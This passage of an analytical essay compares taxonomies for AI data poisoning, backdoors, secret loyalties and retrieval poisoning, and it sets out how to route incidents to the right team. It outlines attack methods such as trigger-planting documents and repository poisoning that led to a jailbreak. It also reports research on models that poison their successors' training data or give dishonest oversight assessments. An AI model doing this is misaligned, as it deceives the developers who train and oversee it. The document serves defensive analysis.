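Hershkovitz illustrates the threat with four cases that he calls real-world, but they don't show hostile data spreading through a whole system in practice. Two were research: the work on Wikipedia and LAION, and a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In the other two, Tay and the Pravda network, it is unclear whether a model learned from the hostile text.

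He recommends that governments assume some poisoning will occur and practise working with AI output that is plausible but unreliable. This advice doesn't depend on the four cases, because a model's ordinary mistakes can also be plausible. In such an exercise, an organiser could put a false claim into a test system and see whether analysts notice it and know what to do next.

### From sabotage to secret loyalties

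Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, focus on the most advanced models and on attacks that change the model itself. They divide these attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They rank three forms of subversion by sophistication.

| Attack | What the model does | How hard it is to detect, according to Banerjee and Aarne |
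|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse or wastes computing power | Relatively easy with performance tests |
| Systematic ideological bias | Favours one political side | Relatively easy with standard evaluations |
| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves when it meets a trigger | Harder, especially if it needs two triggers and testers use only one |
| Secret loyalty | Works for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger | Potentially very hard, because the model could hide its aims from testers |

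A secret loyalty would require a model that understands its situation well enough to plan on the attacker's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models couldn't yet do this but might be able to soon. Their scheme separates this attack from ordinary backdoors, which most catalogues don't do. The difference matters because testers who search for a trigger won't find one in a model that doesn't need it.

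These catalogues may be too optimistic about detecting bias, which the audits in *Phantom Transfer* caught only some of the time. Testers also have to know what to ask, because a standard set of political questions could reveal a strong bias towards the Chinese Communist Party but not a preference for one brand of kettle.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning pre-training and post-training data the main ways to carry out these attacks. In their fictional scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives break into an AI company, study its data filters and fill public code repositories with text that will pass them. A coding agent trained on that text adds subtle flaws to software only when it recognises American code. A catalogue that covered only ordinary break-ins or only data poisoning would describe this attack incompletely.

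Banerjee and Aarne also cite a case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. They write that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from this text and that users could then get around its safety restrictions. If so, one person poisoned a major model through public data. To confirm that the behaviour came from training, someone would need to reproduce it with web search switched off.

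Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence: securing the company's computers, checking the training data, testing the finished model and, in case these fail, monitoring or blocking what the model does in use. They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards, because they see no single framework that maps the threats to integrity, defines levels of security and gives concrete advice. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy map many of these threats, but neither defines levels for developers to aim for.

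Their scheme leaves out most attacks on retrieved content, because they define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes to the AI system. When a search assistant repeats the competitor's false recall story from a web page, nobody has changed its model, its training data or the computers it runs on, so its developer could still meet every requirement for integrity.

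## The same cases under different taxonomies

In the 1990s, teams that responded to computer break-ins couldn't combine their reports because each team used its own terms. To fix this, Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, proposed a shared taxonomy. They drew on incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a US response team founded after the Internet Worm of 1988, and set out six tests that a good taxonomy should pass:

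- Exclusive: an attack that belongs in one category belongs in no other.
- Exhaustive: the categories cover every possible attack.
- Unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where an attack belongs.
- Repeatable: different people who classify the same attack get the same result.
- Accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt.
- Useful: the classification helps people understand the field.

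Some of these tests are still in use. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs* (computer security incident response teams) lists exclusive categories and ease of use among the field's good practices.

Howard and Longstaff didn't expect any taxonomy to pass all six tests, and some of the tests conflict. For example, broad categories are easier to keep mutually exclusive but less useful. One older scheme sorted attacks into corruption, leakage and denial of service. Most attacks fit just one of these, but a security team can't learn much about what to do from knowing that an attack corrupted information. A complete list of attack methods would be more informative but too long to use. Adding an "other" category makes any list exhaustive but gives no information about the attacks in that category.

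Comparing incident counts from year to year also requires stable categories, but attacks change. CESNET's *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, a guide from the Czech academic network, warns that rigid taxonomies become outdated and gives Howard and Longstaff's as an example.

Attackers often combine methods, so it is hard to make categories exclusive. Howard and Longstaff dealt with this by classifying each part of an attack separately. In their scheme, an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target and gets an unauthorised result, and each part has its own list of categories. If several tools fit, the analyst records only the most sophisticated one. This rule makes the categories exclusive in practice but loses information about the other tools.

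### Six cases in five schemes

The table classifies six cases under five schemes. "Two" means the scheme's definitions support two answers, and "none" means the scheme has no category of its own for the case. The column for Barreno and colleagues shows only whether an attack is causative (it changes what the system learns) or exploratory (it doesn't), because their categories of harm assume a filter. The OWASP column uses the 2026 list for language-model applications, and the INSS column uses the broad definition by Hershkovitz. The table leaves out codes for an attack's effect, such as OWASP's misinformation entry, because they would apply to almost every row.

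| Case | Barreno and colleagues | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP | INSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planted documents that link a trigger to gibberish | Two: causative when planted, exploratory when someone enters the trigger | Two: .023 backdoor poisoning, .013 data poisoning | T0020 Poison Training Data | LLM05 | Data poisoning |
| A false Wikipedia edit, timed for a snapshot that a developer trains on | Causative | .024 targeted poisoning | T0020 | LLM05 | Data poisoning |
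| A forum comment that a research agent reads | Exploratory | .015 indirect prompt injection | Two: T0070 RAG Poisoning, T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | LLM05 | Data poisoning |
| False thumbs-up ratings | Causative | None; nearest is .013 | None; nearest is T0020 | LLM05 | Data poisoning |
| A propaganda network | Two: causative if trained on, exploratory if retrieved | Two: .013 if trained on, .015 if retrieved | Two: T0020 if trained on, T0070 if retrieved | LLM05 | Data poisoning |
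| An altered dataset, uploaded again for agents to find | Exploratory | .015 | Two: T0019 Publish Poisoned Datasets, T0099 | LLM05 | Data poisoning |

Nine of the 30 cells have a mark, and only the Wikipedia edit has a single classification in every scheme. This assumes that a developer trains on the snapshot. If a RAG system retrieved the edited article instead, NIST's code for the same edit would change from .024 to .015.

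The 250 documents get two NIST codes because of how the index is arranged. The attack makes the model answer in gibberish, which is an availability violation because the model is useless for that request. But the index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning only under integrity and privacy. An analyst who classifies the attack by its mechanism would therefore choose .023 (backdoor poisoning), while one who looks under availability would find only .013.

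The altered dataset falls under two ATLAS techniques for a different reason. T0019 covers the attacker publishing a poisoned dataset, and T0099 covers the dataset reaching the agent through a tool that fetched it.

The OWASP and INSS columns have no marks, but they also have the same answer for every case. The definitions are so broad that they leave no room for disagreement, but they also don't distinguish between the attacks. Hershkovitz does divide data poisoning further, by the attacker's goal and by how the attacker changes the data. His subclasses would separate the 250 documents (a backdoor) and the false ratings (wrong labels) from the other cases, but would not distinguish a page the model was trained on from one it retrieved.

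### Measuring agreement between analysts

Repeatability can be measured by having two analysts classify the same incident reports without consulting each other. Simply counting how often they agree makes broad schemes look better than they are, because two people who put nearly everything in one category will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

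$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of reports on which the analysts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two analysts classify 100 reports under a broad scheme. Each labels 90 of them data poisoning and 10 something else, and they agree on 86. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. Under a finer scheme with five equally common categories, they agree on 70 reports. Chance agreement is 20%, so kappa is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. The analysts disagree more than twice as often under the finer scheme, but their agreement exceeds chance by much more.

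Such a test would need reports as incomplete as real ones. If a report describes only a chatbot's false answer, the analysts may not know whether the model learned the claim or retrieved it, and would then have to guess how to classify the case under any taxonomy that separates the two.

### Is retrieval poisoning data poisoning or prompt injection?

The best argument for calling retrieval poisoning a kind of data poisoning is that the same planted page can poison both training data and retrieved content. Marlow's competitor publishes the false recall story once and doesn't need to know whether a crawler or a search tool will pick it up. Hershkovitz stresses that in both cases a user can be misled without ever seeing the original page. The distinction also doesn't matter to a forum moderator, who only has to find and delete the post.

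But retrieving a page doesn't change the model's weights. Fendley and colleagues therefore limit poisoning to attacks on training and fine-tuning, and Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* also treats data poisoning as interference with training. The difference affects how to repair the system and which measurements make sense. For example, fine-tuning can't remove a page from a search index, so there is no point in testing whether the page persists after further fine-tuning.

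Vassilev and colleagues classify retrieval poisoning as indirect prompt injection because the attacker needs the same access for both. The main objection is that retrieval poisoning can consist of planting a false claim, which contains no instruction.

Many of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list for indirect prompt injection deal only with instructions, so they wouldn't stop the recall story. Others limit what a model can do after it reads hostile text, for example by giving several models different permissions. These wouldn't stop the story either, because a shopping assistant doesn't need special permission to repeat a lie about a kettle.

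This suggests that retrieval poisoning should have its own class. When the assistant reports the recall, it is summarising a bad source. Its model hasn't been altered and it isn't following a hidden instruction, so the defender has to improve how the system chooses and checks sources.

However, adding a class for every such difference would make the list too long to use. Gyevnár and colleagues distinguish their altered datasets from training-data poisoning, prompt injection and RAG poisoning, which they say targets a source the attacker knows the system will use. They call their attack "indirect data poisoning", although it doesn't touch the model's training data. They also warn that AI companies may later collect the altered datasets for training, which would make the attack data poisoning in the narrow sense too.

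In their datasets, the line between a claim and an instruction isn't always clear. One README contained criticism of the methods behind the original dataset. That is a claim, but an agent that believes it may drop the original data, just as if it had been told to. The researchers also added scripts for loading or processing the data, and scripts are instructions for a computer.

Much of the disagreement goes away if "retrieval poisoning" describes how hostile text reaches the model and "indirect prompt injection" describes what the text contains. An attack can then be either, both or neither.

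| How the text reaches the model | It contains only a false claim | It contains an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Search or a document collection | Retrieval poisoning | Retrieval poisoning and indirect prompt injection |
| A file that the user uploads | Neither | Indirect prompt injection |

Under this scheme, the recall page is retrieval poisoning but not prompt injection. If the competitor adds a hidden instruction to leave Marlow out of the answer, the page becomes both, and the operator needs defences against both. A misleading brochure that a shopper uploads is neither, although it may still lead the assistant to a wrong answer.

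### Are false ratings training data?

When a model learns from users' ratings, a false rating becomes part of its training data. This is the main reason to classify feedback manipulation as data poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues do when they discuss human feedback. Feedback manipulation also fits the threat model of Fendley and colleagues, in which an attacker can change an example's label without changing its text. The repair is the same as for other kinds of data poisoning.

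A user who only rates answers has less control than someone who writes training examples. Hillel and colleagues found that false ratings work better for strengthening what a model can already do than for teaching it a new false fact. An attacker who could write the training examples would put the false fact in them.

A separate category for feedback attacks also helps analysts notice them. NIST lists "query access", the ability to send a system questions, as an attacker capability and links it to prompt injection and to stealing prompts or models. A chatbot user who can click thumbs-up has query access plus a little control over the training data. An analyst who thinks of users only as people who send queries could overlook the ratings.

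False votes on the LMArena leaderboard can't count as training-data poisoning unless a developer trains on them.

Treating feedback as a separate route is more practical for most companies, because the people who can stop an attack through feedback manage accounts and ratings and may have nothing to do with collecting web pages. The developer can still record the result as poisoned training data when deciding how to repair the model. A dishonest annotator who writes prompts and judges answers is a borderline case, because he supplies both the text and the label.

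### Should intent define a category?

Pages written for generative engine optimisation (GEO) can look much like propaganda. Both may present one organisation's message as the view of several independent sources, and both aim to change a chatbot's answers. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports that marketing companies, like states and hackers, have started testing ways to influence AI answers. If a category required hostile intent, an analyst would often have to guess the writer's motive before naming the attack.

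Howard and Longstaff avoid this problem by recording the attacker and the objective separately from the method. A company that plants pages to sell kettles and a government that plants them to justify a war can use the same method for different objectives, financial gain and political gain. Under Howard and Longstaff's definition, an act is an attack, whatever its motive, if it is deliberate and its intended result is unauthorised, meaning that the system's owner or administrator hasn't approved it.

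Under this definition, a GEO page that breaks Google's rules on manipulating AI responses is an attack on Google, but it may not be an attack on an assistant whose operator allows such pages. Howard and Longstaff accept this kind of variation for ordinary computers, where administrators set different rules. The definition protects operators better than users, though. If an operator approved misleading paid recommendations, a shopper who believed them would be deceived, but the definition would not count this as an attack.

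Their categories of attacker also fit poisoning badly. "Corporate raiders" are employees who attack a competitor's computers for financial gain. Marlow's competitor has that motive, but he gets somebody else's AI system to mislead Marlow's customers without attacking Marlow's computers.

Motive is still worth recording when someone knows it. A prosecutor may have to prove intent, and Europol designed its taxonomy partly to help response teams share information with the police. An official who enforces sanctions needs to know who paid for a page. But an operator can remove a false page from an index without knowing the motive or who paid, so the record should allow "unknown" for both.

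### When an AI system poisons its successor

A model could also be the attacker. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) at Amazon classify ways a model might pursue its own aims. One of their seven categories covers attempts to influence later AI systems. It includes a subcategory called training data poisoning, in which a model writes or changes data that developers may use to train its successor, for example to give the successor a bias or a backdoor. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so a model could do this without breaking into any system.

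In another subcategory, fake oversight, a model that evaluates its successor gives dishonest assessments. If the developer trained the successor on those assessments, this would also be feedback manipulation.

The researchers tested 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in simulated scenarios and detected risky behaviour at rates from 14% to 73%, depending on the model. These rates cover all seven categories, but they are not evidence that any model has poisoned its successor's data.

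Schemes that classify attacks by route handle this case easily. Poisoned training data belongs under ATLAS's T0020 whether a person or a model wrote it. The case is harder to fit into Howard and Longstaff's scheme, which defines an attacker as an individual and classifies programs that operate independently, such as worms, as tools. Their scheme works if a person has given the model a secret loyalty, because the model is then acting for a human attacker. If the model developed the aim itself, the scheme would identify a tool but no attacker.

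Intent is even harder to establish for a model than for a person. Kumarage and colleagues use a definition that requires the model to intend that developers will train on the data. They look for signs of intent partly in the model's written reasoning, but acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't always match what a model does. A model might also pass on a bias unintentionally, through answers that look harmless, like those in *Phantom Transfer*. A developer who found such a bias in a new model couldn't tell from the data whether the old model had planted it deliberately.

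The attacker's identity still matters for defence. Tracking where data came from helps against outsiders, but in this case the records would correctly show that the developer's own model wrote the data, which won't raise suspicion if the developer trusts that model. The developer would have to check the model's output as carefully as text from a stranger.

### One incident sent to different teams

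Suppose a shopping assistant retrieves a page from one of Marlow's competitors and starts telling customers that Marlow recalled its travel kettle. A company that sorts incidents by NIST's taxonomy would classify this as indirect prompt injection and might send it to the team that secures the application. The team looks for hidden instructions, finds none and closes the case as an ordinary mistake by the model.

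A company that uses OWASP's list would classify the same incident as data poisoning and might send it to the team that manages training data. That team would search the training text and find nothing, because the page is newer than the model. If a separate team runs the search index at each company, then under either classification the report would not reach the people who can remove the page.

If 100 shoppers a day get the false answer and the wrong team takes three days to close the case, the mistake leads to another 300 false answers. Someone could prevent this by testing the assistant before assigning the report, asking about the kettle several times with search on and several times with search off, without mentioning a recall. If the claim appears only with search on, the report should go to the team that runs the index. If it also appears with search off, the training-data team should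 investigate.

The company can still use a broad label such as "data poisoning" for its annual statistics. CESNET notes that reports on common types of attack don't need very detailed categories. But the company needs a record with separate fields to assign the work, much as Howard and Longstaff proposed.

| Field | Entry for the recall story |
|---|---|
| Route | Web page in the search index |
| Content | False claim, no instruction |
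| Does the claim appear with search off? | No |
| Result | False answer about product safety |
| Attacker | Unknown |
| Objective | Unknown |

This is enough to send the report to the right team. The team can remove the page while somebody else tries to find out who owns the website.
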